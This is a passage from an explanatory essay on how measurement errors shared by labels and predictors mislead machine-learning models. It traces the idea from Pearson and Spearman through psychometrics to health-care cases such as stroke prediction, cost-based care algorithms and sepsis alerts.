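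Lee-St. John and colleagues use benign overfitting to divide label errors into two kinds. *Orthogonal* outcome error is random and unrelated to what causes the predictors or their systematic errors. They argue that a flexible model with many predictors can fit this error with little harm to its predictions, so cleaning the labels brings little benefit. *Collinear* outcome error is systematic and correlated with patterns in the predictors. The model can't distinguish it from a real cause of the outcome, so they recommend cleaning the labels or using information about each measurement's source.

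The distinction explains why a model can tolerate one error and learn another, but a single source can produce both kinds. In the linear example, the hospital's coding adds 0.5M to the label, and this term has a variance of 0.25. X2 can predict half of that variance, and the model learns that half. The other half behaves like random noise in training, even though its cause is systematic. How much of an error is collinear therefore depends on the predictors as well as the error.

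The advice about orthogonal error also needs caution. It depends on benign overfitting, as Lee-St. John and colleagues acknowledge, and the experiment with random CIFAR-10 labels shows that benign overfitting may not occur. Random errors in yes-or-no labels can also distort predicted probabilities, as in the earlier example of the clerk who mistypes one diagnosis in ten.

They call the failure caused by collinear error "malignant overfitting". In their glossary, the term applies when a common systematic error affects both the outcome and the predictors, which is shared measurement error. Elsewhere they connect it with collinear error in general, which can also include errors that an accurately measured predictor, such as a patient's sex, helps predict.

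The term has some merit as a warning to readers who know about benign overfitting that fitting label errors is not always harmless. It would also be correct if "overfitting" meant any learning from labels that moves a model further from the truth.

But under that definition, a model with two weights and unlimited data could overfit, and the word would no longer refer to accidents of a sample. The name also suggests the wrong remedies, since a developer who hears "overfitting" will probably collect more data, simplify the model or increase the penalty. Lee-St. John and colleagues themselves describe the outcome as "robust but invalid predictions", whereas overfitted predictions usually change when the developer trains on another sample. "Malignant overfitting" is therefore a misleading name for a model that has correctly learned a lasting pattern in faulty labels.

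### Data leakage and shortcuts

Data leakage occurs when the training data contain information the model will not have when it is used, or when test cases slip into the training set. Suppose a hospital wants to predict at admission whether doctors will diagnose kidney disease during the stay. If one input lists all drugs ordered during the stay, it includes drugs doctors ordered because of the diagnosis. The held-out records contain the same list, so the model passes its test. It fails once the hospital uses it at admission, when the list is still empty.

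The labels in this example can be entirely correct, and the hospital would notice the failure by comparing predictions with later diagnoses. X2 causes no such failure, because the patient's earlier complaints are available at admission and keep predicting the hospital's recorded labels as long as its coding habits don't change.

Shortcuts are closer than overfitting to the problem of shared error. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut as a model's reliance on a feature that is correlated with the label but irrelevant to the intended way of solving the task. In its main example, a model trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds learns to rely on the presence of water. Every label is correct, but the model misclassifies a landbird standing in front of a lake.

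The definition is broad enough to include spurious proxy features, and the survey mentions measurement error as one source of unwanted correlations. Comparing cases with the same true value again distinguishes these proxy features from features like the background in waterbird images. All waterbirds have the same label, so the background can't help predict it among them, but X2 still predicts which of two equally ill patients has the higher recorded severity.

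This difference affects how developers can find the problem. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data change. They cite models that were meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal markers in scans from different hospitals. A developer with correct labels can look for groups of cases where a model that relies on such correlations does badly, such as landbirds near water for a bird classifier. Some training methods reduce the error in the worst group.

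With shared measurement error, the recorded labels may not show which group is harmed. In the earlier example of the thorough hospital (M = 1) and the other hospital (M = −1), adding X2 lowers the error on the recorded label from 1.0 to 0.875 at both, so a method that minimises the worst group's error would also keep X2.

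## Where does the idea come from?

By the end of the nineteenth century, statisticians knew that two measurements can correlate merely because of how someone took or processed them. In 1897 Karl Pearson, who developed much of the theory of correlation, showed that dividing two unrelated quantities by the same third quantity makes the results correlate. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, whose first edition appeared in 1911, derives the size of the effect. Let X1, X2 and X3 be uncorrelated, and let v1, v2 and v3 be their standard deviations divided by their means. The correlation between X1/X3 and X2/X3 is then approximately

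v3² / √((v1² + v3²)(v2² + v3²))

Dividing two measurements by a third can make the ratios correlated even when the three measurements are uncorrelated. Someone could measure three bones in each of many skulls, shuffle the measurements into random groups of three, and still find a correlation between the ratios of two bones to the third. The correlation would be about 0.5 if all three bones had the same relative spread. Pearson called this "spurious correlation".

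When two rates share a denominator, an error in the denominator distorts both. Suppose a researcher compares burglary and asthma rates across districts, using the same population estimates for both. Where the estimate is too low, both rates come out too high. Suppose also that the true rates are unrelated, that each varies by 20% between districts, and that the population estimates are typically off by 10%. The recorded rates will then correlate at about 0.1² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.2.

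However, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that causes sometimes act on the ratios themselves, and then the spurious correlation is between the absolute quantities. The arithmetic is the same whether the causes act on the ratios or on the absolute quantities, so a researcher needs to know how the data arose.

Pearson also used the word "spurious" for mixtures. A lecture slide, *Pearson's Shock*, quotes him on groups that show no "organic correlation" individually but do show a correlation when pooled. The linear hospital example is such a mixture. Within a single hospital, M is constant and the number of minor complaints (X2) is unrelated to the recorded severity (Y). When the developer pools the hospitals, X2 and Y correlate at 0.5/√(2 × 1.5), or about 0.29. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Pearson and Yule with the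 main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used over the following century, so warnings about correlation date from the method's early years.

### Errors that observers share

Astronomers had earlier found systematic error in their own eyesight and reaction times. In 1796 the British Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant whose timings of stars crossing a wire in the telescope differed from his own by 800 milliseconds. Astronomers later called such differences the "personal equation". In *On Errors of Observation* (1893), the psychologist James McKeen Cattell explained that repeated observation can make the variable part of the error as small as desired. But he added that comparisons between astronomers had revealed constant errors, which were far more serious and which the method of least squares, the standard way to combine observations, could not deal with.

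Averaging several observers' results removes their constant errors only if the observers err independently. In *On the Mathematical Theory of Errors of Judgment* (1902), Pearson tested whether they do, using small groups of observers who bisected lines by eye and judged the position of a moving bright line. Their errors were correlated even though they worked separately. This correlation limits how much averaging can reduce error. If any two observers' errors correlate at 0.3, for example, the average of 100 observers has 31% of the error variance of a single observer, compared with 1% if the errors were independent.

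The Royal Society asked two referees to assess the paper. Turner (1901), in *Referee's report by Herbert Hall Turner*, called its main point "distinctly new" and expected Pearson would have to insist on it strongly to overcome the traditional theory of errors. Shaw (1901), in *Referee's report by William Napier Shaw*, also recommended publication, though he found the paper inflated and admitted he did not know the mathematical literature.

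### Spearman's correction and what it assumes

Measurement error can also make a correlation look weaker than it is, as the psychologist Charles Spearman showed in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things* (1904). If the errors in two measures are random and unrelated, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by σxσy/(σx₁σy₁), where σx and σy are the standard deviations of the true values and σx₁ and σy₁ are those of the measurements. If true differences between people make up 80% of the variance in each measure, for example, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.4. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* and Spearman's *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* (1910) both point out that more observations do not correct this.

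Spearman's remedy was to measure everything twice. The correlation between the two measurements of the same thing shows how much random error they contain, and the corrected correlation is

observed correlation / √(r(x1, x2) × r(y1, y2))

Here x1 and x2 are the two measurements of one quantity, and y1 and y2 are those of the other. The correction assumes that, of the two true values and four errors involved, only the true values correlate with each other. *The Importance of the Assumption of Uncorrelated Errors in Psychometric Theory* (2014) lists this correction among several basic results in psychological measurement that depend on uncorrelated errors.

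If the errors are correlated, the correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose two questionnaires measure unrelated traits. In each, 60% of the variance comes from the trait and 20% from a lasting habit of agreeing with the questionnaire's statements. The scores then correlate at 0.20, entirely because of the habit. Spearman (1904) used similar arithmetic for two people who each get 20% of their income from a common source, and whose incomes therefore correlate at 0.20 in the simplest case. The trait and the habit both persist when people retake a questionnaire, so their first and second scores on it correlate at 0.80. The correction gives 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, which is further from the true value of zero than the uncorrected 0.20.

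Spearman also suggested a version that uses only correlations between different occasions:

√(r(x1, y2) × r(x2, y1) / (r(x1, x2) × r(y1, y2)))

This version still works when an error, such as a bad mood, affects both questionnaires on the same day, as long as the error doesn't return on the second day. A lasting habit does return, so the result is still 0.25. To remove its influence, a researcher would have to measure the traits with a different method.

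### Thorndike and the halo

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike found the same problem in ratings of people. *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920) examined data that included army officers' ratings of their subordinates. For three of the officers, ratings of physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with ratings of intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike considered such correlations too high and too similar to one another to reflect the men's real qualities. He concluded that a rater's general impression of a person, which he called a "halo", influences the rating of every quality.

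A model that predicted an officer's ratings of leadership from the same officer's ratings of physique would learn partly from the halo effect. But Thorndike's case rested mainly on his judgement of what the true correlations could plausibly be. Physique might really have helped a soldier to lead, and no one could tell from the ratings alone how much of the 0.39 correlation came from the halo effect.

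### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate the two in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. The following table gives an invented example in which teachers rate pupils' sociability and diligence, and the pupils describe themselves in a questionnaire.

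| | Sociability, teacher | Diligence, teacher | Sociability, questionnaire | Diligence, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability, teacher | (0.80) | | | |
| Diligence, teacher | 0.40 | (0.80) | | |
| Sociability, questionnaire | 0.50 | 0.10 | (0.70) | |
| Diligence, questionnaire | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.70) |

The figures in brackets are each measure's correlation with its repeat. They show that the measures are fairly consistent, but a teacher can make the same error each time.

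*Convergent validity* means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Here the teacher's rating and the questionnaire correlate at 0.50 for both sociability and diligence. If either correlation were near zero, at least one method would be failing to measure that trait.

*Discriminant validity* means that measures of different traits do not correlate too highly. The 0.50 should exceed both the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.10, and those between different traits measured by the same method, which are 0.40 for teachers and 0.30 for questionnaires. Both conditions hold, though the teachers' ratings come close to failing the second. With a stronger halo, the 0.40 could rise to 0.55, and a teacher's ratings of two different traits would correlate more highly than measurements of one trait by two methods.

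The correlation between sociability and diligence is 0.40 when a single teacher rates both, but 0.10 when the two measurements don't share a method. The difference shows the influence of the shared method.

We constructed the table so that each trait accounts for half the variance of its measures, the teacher's general impression accounts for 30% of the variance in the ratings, and the pupil's answering habits account for 20% in the questionnaires. The true correlation between the traits is 0.20. The correlation across methods is therefore 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, and the teacher's impression raises it by 0.30 within the ratings, to 0.40. If a researcher had only the ratings, Spearman's basic correction would give 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. Spearman's other version, which uses two methods instead of two occasions, gives the correct figure, 0.10/0.50 = 0.20.

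This works only if the two methods have separate errors. Suppose the pupils have heard their teachers' opinions and describe themselves the same way, which adds 0.10 to every correlation between the methods. Convergent validity rises from 0.50 to 0.60, so the measures look better, but the estimated correlation between the traits also rises, from 0.20 to 0.33. Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted the methods to be as different as possible. The same applies to reference labels, since a second doctor who reads the first doctor's notes may repeat the first doctor's mistakes.

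### How much of a measurement comes from the method?

Researchers have since used such matrices to estimate how much of the variance in typical measures comes from the method. Joseph Cote and Ronald Buckley combined 70 studies in *Estimating Trait, Method, and Error Variance* (1987). They attributed an average of 41.7% of the variance to the trait, 26.3% to the method and 32.0% to random error. The method's share ranged from 15.8% in marketing to 30.5% in education. It was 22.5% for measures of job performance and 40.7% for those of attitudes.

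If two measures have this average composition and share a method that affects both in the same way, their observed correlation is 0.417 times the true correlation, plus 0.263. If they use different methods that have nothing in common, the 0.263 term is zero.

| True correlation between the constructs | Observed with the same method | Observed with different methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
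| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Measuring two variables with the same method raises weak correlations above their true value, but random measurement error keeps strong ones below it. The two effects cancel when the true correlation is about 0.45.

*Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) reviewed the evidence and listed possible causes, from the rater's mood to the wording and order of the questions. Across the comparisons it collected, one measure accounted for about 35% of the variance in another (a correlation of roughly 0.59) when common method variance was present and about 11% (roughly 0.33) when it was not.

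But this comparison probably overstates the effect of shared error. An employee knows things about their own work that a supervisor does not, so replacing the employee's answers with the supervisor's can remove accurate information as well as shared error.

### Is the problem overstated?

In *Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?* (2006), the organisational psychologist Paul Spector disputed the idea that a questionnaire adds the same error to everything it measures. If it did, he reasoned, all its measures should correlate, yet many questionnaire studies contain pairs of measures that hardly correlate. He also pointed out that correlations within one method are not always higher than correlations between methods, and that suspected causes of shared error, such as people's wish to make a good impression, often explain little when researchers measure them. He recommended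 dropping the general idea of method variance and asking instead which specific biases affect each measure.

Low correlations are a strong argument against a uniform effect. Given the averages above, two measures would be uncorrelated only if their constructs correlated at −0.63, and such strong negative relationships can't be common enough to explain all the low correlations. But shared error could still be large in some cases. Cote and Buckley's averages hid large differences between fields and types of measure, and a few badly affected measures are enough to distort the results of a study that relies on them.

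Larry Williams and Barbara Brown showed in 1994 that shared method can lower a correlation as well as raise it, so a low correlation does not rule out shared-method error. Charles Lance and colleagues took a position between the two sides in *Method Effects, Measurement Error, and Substantive Conclusions* (2010). They attributed 18% of the variance to method, less than Cote and Buckley had, and found that random error largely offset the inflation from shared method, leaving observed correlations close to the true ones on average.

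Podsakoff and other colleagues returned to common method bias in a 2024 review subtitled "It's Bad, It's Complex, It's Widespread, and It's Not Easy to Fix".

The offset that Lance and colleagues described gives little protection against spurious features in a predictive model. It can bring a correlation near its true value when the constructs are related, but a spurious proxy feature may be unrelated to what the label is meant to measure. The true correlation is then zero, as in the first row of the table, and random error has nothing to weaken. Spector's advice to look for specific biases suits developers well, because they need to know which of their predictors share an error with the label, and they can't learn that from an average over 70 studies of other measures.

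### Dependent misclassification in epidemiology

Epidemiologists came to the problem through yes-or-no variables, such as whether someone smoked and whether they fell ill. They had long relied on a rule of thumb that errors in recording an exposure weaken its association with a disease, provided the errors do not depend on who has the disease. The rule reassured them because it implied that an association found in poor data would be stronger in good data.

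Petter Kristensen's *Bias from Nondifferential but Dependent Misclassification of Exposure and Outcome* (1992) showed that the rule can fail when errors in a person's exposure and outcome tend to occur together, as they do in the table of 1,000 clinic patients. The same year, Michel Chavance and colleagues examined the effect of correlated errors on a study of handedness and immune disorders.

The danger is greatest for rare conditions. Suppose two unrelated conditions each affect 1% of 100,000 people, so that ten people have both. If a fault wrongly records both conditions for one person in a thousand, it adds about 100 false cases to those ten, and the odds ratio rises from 1 to about 11. In the clinic example, the software corrupted a tenth of all records, yet the odds ratio was only 3.8. A developer who predicts a rare disease from rare past diagnoses could therefore train a model mostly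 on shared errors even when 99.9% of the records are correct.

Psychologists mostly asked how much of a measure's variance came from the method, and they needed several methods to find out. Epidemiologists working on the same problem asked how much errors distorted the estimated effect of an exposure, and some, like Tang and colleagues, tried to correct the estimate. Causal diagrams such as those of Hernán and Cole later let researchers show the source of a shared error as a common cause of two recorded values.

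### How the idea entered machine learning

Statisticians had a good reason to worry less about measurement error when their aim was prediction. If a doctor will predict heart disease from a single blood pressure reading, a model trained on single readings gives the right predictions. Correcting the model for random error, so that it describes the effect of a patient's long-term blood pressure, would make those predictions worse. But this reasoning assumes that the label is the outcome the doctor cares about. If the label contains an error that the predictors share, the model learns to predict the label with its error, not the outcome itself.

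Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, raised the problem for models in health care, where both the predictors and the outcome are measured imperfectly. They warned that algorithms could reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgement. They distinguished this concern from the usual questions about whether a model captures causes or remains stable over time.

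Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach made the link to psychometrics explicit in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that many harms from algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement, and recommended checks including convergent and discriminant validity.

However, much of the later work treated the error as a property of the label alone. The best-known case, a model that predicted healthcare spending in place of medical need, led researchers to ask whether developers had chosen the right label and whether the error differed between groups. Both questions are important, but researchers can answer them without checking whether the same source of error also affected the predictors. Campbell and Fiske's matrix, by contrast, requires researchers to record the method behind every measure. A developer who receives a table of patient data often has no such record,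 so cannot tell which columns the hospital's coders produced.

Machine learning also made the problem harder. A psychologist who correlates two questionnaires can see that the same people filled in both, but a model may combine thousands of columns into a feature that nobody chose. A hospital or court may also act on each prediction, which affects individuals. Lee-St. John and colleagues returned attention to the predictors with their account of "malignant overfitting".

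The measure of success also changed. In the invented school data, a teacher's rating of sociability explains 16% of the variance in the same teacher's rating of diligence, but only 2% of the variance in diligence itself. A psychologist would treat most of the 16% as inflation and try to remove it, while a developer who tests the model on held-out ratings from the same teachers would count all of it as accuracy.

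## What happens when the same records supply the labels and the predictors?

Most of the well-documented cases come from health care. A patient's past diagnoses, tests and bills are on record because the patient sought care and someone wrote it down. The same is true of the diagnosis or bill that a model learns to predict. People who use little care therefore tend to have short histories and few recorded outcomes, no matter how ill they are.

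*Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) describes how missing records affect the predictors. An algorithm that ranks emergency patients partly by past diagnoses can't distinguish a patient who has never had heart failure from one whose heart failure was recorded only at another hospital, so the second patient gets too low a score. The labels can have the same gap. If that patient returns to the other hospital with another episode of heart failure, the first hospital's records won't include it, and the low score will look correct.

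### The stroke model

Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a deliberately simple model to show the problem. They used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict which emergency department patients would later have a stroke. The predictors were demographic data and all diagnoses in the electronic records from the year before their visit, grouped into clinical categories.

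They then listed the six predictors with the largest coefficients. A doctor would expect two of them, an earlier stroke, which came first, and a history of cardiovascular disease. The other four were accidental injury, a benign breast lump, colonoscopy and sinusitis.

They attribute this to how strokes are recorded. A stroke is brain damage from a blocked or burst blood vessel, but a hospital records one only if the patient notices symptoms and comes in, and a doctor suspects a stroke and diagnoses it. People who see a doctor about sinusitis or have a colonoscopy seek care and can get it, so they have longer medical histories and their strokes are more likely to be recorded. The error that the label and predictors share is the difference between illness and recorded illness, which depends on how much care a person uses.

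The question in the paper's title is whether machine learning automates "moral hazard", economists' term for people using more of a service when insurance pays for it. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to examine for stroke would direct more care to patients who already use a lot of it.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 10,000 people use care readily and 10,000 rarely do, and 2% of each group have a stroke. The hospital records 90% of the strokes in the first group and 60% in the second. In the previous year, 10% of the first group and 2% of the second had a colonoscopy. A stroke then appears in the records of 1.70% of people who had a colonoscopy and 1.49% of those who did not, although the true rate is 2% for both. The odds ratio is about 1.15, so the coefficient for colonoscopy in a logistic regression is about 0.14, the natural logarithm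 of that ratio.

In this example, even a predictor that identified frequent users of care perfectly would have an odds ratio of only about 1.5 (a coefficient of 0.41). A larger coefficient would require a wider gap in recording or a predictor that was also associated with real strokes.

### What a list of coefficients can prove

A coefficient in the stroke model compares the odds of a recorded stroke between patients with and without a given earlier diagnosis, with the other predictors held equal. Like the importance scores, it can't show how much of the difference comes from illness and how much from record-keeping.

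A large coefficient may also be due to chance. Ranking predictors by coefficient size favours rare diagnoses, because their coefficients can be large but very uncertain when based on only a few cases. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury as statistically significant predictors in the stroke model. However, the standard errors that Mullainathan and Obermeyer report are too large for either screening or sinusitis to be statistically significant.

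The checklist adds that the three predictors are irrelevant to stroke and merely represent high use of health care. This is plausible, but the coefficients do not establish it. A blow to the neck can tear an artery and cause a stroke, and heavy drinkers have more accidents and more strokes. Some patients stop taking blood thinners before a colonoscopy, which can briefly raise their risk of stroke. A visit for a minor complaint may reflect poor general health that the other predictors do not capture.

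Medically sensible predictors may also share errors with the labels. An earlier stroke does raise the risk of another, but a hospital coder can also mistake an old stroke in a patient's notes for a new one, which would strengthen the link between past and future stroke codes. The largest coefficient on the list could therefore partly reflect the same kind of error as the strange ones.

A 2024 working paper by Philip supports one step of the explanation, that a recorded stroke depends on testing. Philip followed patients in Florida through emergency departments, hospital wards and outpatient clinics in 2016 and 2017. When a doctor misses a stroke, the patient often returns to hospital soon afterwards, so a stroke diagnosis at the second visit can reveal a mistake at the first. Philip found that doctors missed strokes more often in Black patients, mostly because they tested these patients less.

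This method can only find missed strokes in people who come back, so it would overlook those who avoid or cannot reach hospitals, who are the people Mullainathan and Obermeyer's explanation is about. Philip's findings also do not show that patients with sinusitis or a breast lump get more tests for stroke. The stroke model is therefore best understood as showing that shared error could produce such a list, not how much of the list it did produce.

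### Health costs as a measure of need

The bias checklist puts the stroke model under "modeling bias" and a model that predicts health costs under "label bias". But both models learn from records that reflect how much care people receive, which affects the predictors as well as the label.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the cost model. Health systems use such software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*, report that the product they studied covered 70 million people a year in the United States, and that estimates for the whole market ranged from 150 to 200 million.

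Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe how the software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict costs in the next. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost entered the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration. To compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score, the researchers counted their active chronic conditions. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been equally ill.

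The software predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the study, reports that they had 28% more chronic illness at the threshold for automatic enrolment. Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, largely because they had less access to care.

The gap at equal scores shows that cost is a biased label for need. The accuracy of the cost predictions suggests that the predictors share the bias. Suppose that equally ill White and Black patients cost $10,000 and $8,000 a year. If the software's inputs showed exactly how ill each patient was and nothing else, it would predict the same cost for both and overestimate the costs of Black patients. In fact it didn't overestimate them, even though race was not among its inputs, probably because past claims also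 reveal how much care people can get. A patient who couldn't get an appointment last year has few claims from that year and will probably have low costs this year too.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* notes that cost reflects access, insurance coverage, referral patterns and how readily clinicians respond, as well as illness. All of these tend to persist from year to year, so they could affect both the claims and the later costs.

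Random error in measuring illness could also explain why the cost predictions are right for both groups. Suppose illness has a variance of 1 in each group, Black patients are 0.4 units more ill on average, and the software measures illness with random error that also has a variance of 1. Among patients with the same measurement, Black patients will be 0.2 units more ill on average, because a given measurement is more likely to be too low for someone from a sicker group. If Black patients also cost 0.2 units less than equally ill White patients, the cost predictions will be right for both groups, even though the predictors contain no information about access to care. But this explanation requires two unrelated quantities to cancel out. A simpler explanation is that the same obstacles to care lowered a patient's bills in both years.

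Another objection concerns what the label is meant to measure. If a health system wants to reduce spending, it needs to know cost, and the label contains no error. *Representational Veracity* points out that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a well-measured indicator of how much care people use. Cost becomes a faulty label only when the programme aims to find the people who need care most.

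### The effect of changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained models to predict other labels, including the number of active chronic conditions, from the same kind of predictors. With that label, the highest-risk group contained a considerably larger share of Black patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later reanalysed health-cost data to study which inputs a model should use. They cite Obermeyer and colleagues' study as evidence that a more direct measure of need can make a model fairer and more accurate.

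Later accounts often give the wrong figures for this result. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, for example, reports that changing the label raised the share of Black patients who would receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In Mullainathan's slides, the higher figure (rounded to 47%) is the share "without bias". It is a benchmark calculated by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, not the result of a relabelled model.

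A relabelled model may fall short of such a benchmark because its new label also comes from medical records. A chronic condition counts only after someone diagnoses it, so people with poor access to care will have too few conditions on record. For the same reason, the 28% gap may understate how much sicker the Black patients were. Hospital admissions may not be a better label. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, warn that admission rates can make people who face barriers to care look healthier than they are.

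But even an imperfect new label can help a great deal. Suppose the developer in the linear hospital example finds a label that contains 0.2M instead of 0.5M, where M is the thoroughness of the hospital's coding. The weight on X2 then falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and the harm it does to predictions of the true value falls from 0.125 to 0.02. The harm is proportional to the square of the label's error, so reducing the error by 60% removes 84% of the harm without any change to the predictors.

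The racial gap may differ in size elsewhere. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers acknowledged they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

### The timing of laboratory tests

A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient, so the order itself carries information, whatever the result. *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) used laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals to compare how well a test's result and its timing predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. For most of the tests compared, timing was the better predictor.

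This shows that doctors' decisions strongly affect the predictors, but it is not a clear case of shared error. Whether a patient dies does not depend on what a doctor writes in the record, so the label is probably accurate for nearly everyone. The timing of tests helps to predict real deaths because doctors test more urgently when patients are in danger. A model that relies on this timing would not be learning an error in the label, though it could still fail if the hospital changed its routines, for instance by moving all blood tests to the morning.

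The situation is different when the label is a diagnosis that depends on testing. Suppose 10% of the patients on each of two wards have a kidney injury that only a blood test can reveal. One ward tests everyone, and the other tests a random half of its patients. The records will show kidney injury in 10% of patients on the first ward and 5% on the second. If a model can infer from other tests how readily each ward orders tests, it will learn to predict twice the risk for patients on the first ward.

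*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* faces this difficulty in predicting complications from up to 39 blood measurements taken over time. The paper acknowledges that sicker patients have more tests and that doctors often order tests because they already suspect a problem. A separate model fills in each patient's missing measurements, but this does not completely hide which tests doctors ordered. The study therefore includes control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes.

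Frequent testing often reflects illness. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Before an operation, anaesthetists grade patients' health on a scale where class 1 means healthy and class 4 means having a disease that is a constant threat to life. Patients in class 4 had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. If a developer removed all information about testing from a model, much of what was lost would be real information about patients' health.

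But the grade is also a clinician's judgement, which an anaesthetist may have based partly on the same records. A long list of tests and drugs can make a patient look sicker, so the association may overstate how closely testing follows illness.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how much a model could learn from clinicians' actions by training neural networks on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions. The fullest model used demographic data, information available at admission, and first-day charges, which show what clinicians ordered but not what the tests found.

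Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models reached 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, close to the results of published models that used the full medical record. They concluded that a model may be "looking over the shoulders" of clinicians by predicting the next step of a plan the clinicians have already made.

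The three outcomes differ in how much error they could share with the charges used as predictors. A hospital that orders many tests may also keep patients longer, whatever their health, so its habits could influence both the charges and the length of stay. Those habits have far less influence on whether the record shows a death, yet the models predicted death best. High accuracy from clinicians' orders therefore does not by itself indicate shared error.

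Researchers need differences in testing that are unrelated to the patients to separate a doctor's habits from a patient's illness. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used differences between emergency shifts, since doctors on some shifts test more patients for heart attack than doctors on others. Their results indicate that doctors test many low-risk patients and fail to test many high-risk ones. Doctors gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. A model that treated a test order as a sign of heart disease would therefore learn these mistakes along with the doctors' real knowledge. If its label also required a test, the label would contain some of the same mistakes.

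### Sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. No single test can confirm it, so researchers construct the label from other entries in the record. A common rule counts a patient as having sepsis if a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture (a test for microbes) within a set time of each other and the patient's organ function declined around then. Other labels use the diagnosis codes on the hospital's bill.

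Under either rule, the label depends partly on what the doctor believed. A model's predictors depend on the same belief if they include orders for cultures or antibiotics, or anything that usually accompanies those orders. If the doctor wrongly suspects an infection, the predictors and the label can both indicate sepsis, and they can both miss it if the doctor overlooks an infection.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 40 of them and order cultures and antibiotics. They do the same for 60 patients without sepsis, 30 of whom have organ failure from another cause, such as heart disease. The recorded label then counts 70 cases, 40 with sepsis and 30 without. A very simple model could raise an alarm whenever a doctor orders a culture.

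| Alarm after an order for a culture | Judged by the recorded label | Judged by the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 50 |
| Share of them who set off an alarm | 100% | 80% |
| Share of the 100 alarms that are correct | 70% | 40% |
| Alarms for sepsis that doctors had overlooked | No such cases on record | 0 of 10 |

The model finds every recorded case but misses all ten patients who most needed an alarm, because their doctors had not suspected anything. Those patients are not labeled as cases either, so testing the model against the label cannot reveal the failure.

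Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of dependence in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used hospital stays at the University of Michigan to test the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product built into a widely used medical records system. When they counted predictions from the entire stay, the model distinguished patients with sepsis well. It did much worse when they counted only predictions from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and was barely better than chance when they counted only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

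This pattern suggests that the model relied heavily on signs that doctors were already treating the patient for sepsis. But part of the decline would occur even in a model that used only vital signs. Blood pressure and heart rate usually get worse as sepsis develops, so prediction is easier for any model later in the stay. Early prediction is hard because the illness is not yet visible, which is also why the doctor has not yet ordered a culture.

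The decline also doesn't show that the labels were wrong. If the doctors were right about every patient, a model that copied them would just be too late to help, a problem closer to data leakage than to shared error. To find out how often the model copied doctors' mistakes, researchers would have to determine which patients had sepsis without relying on those doctors' orders.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested the same product at the same university in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The model was much worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it than its developer had reported, and it missed most of the patients with sepsis. It also identified very few of the patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. One would expect this from a model that relies on signs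 that doctors already suspect sepsis, although these patients may also have had milder or less typical symptoms.

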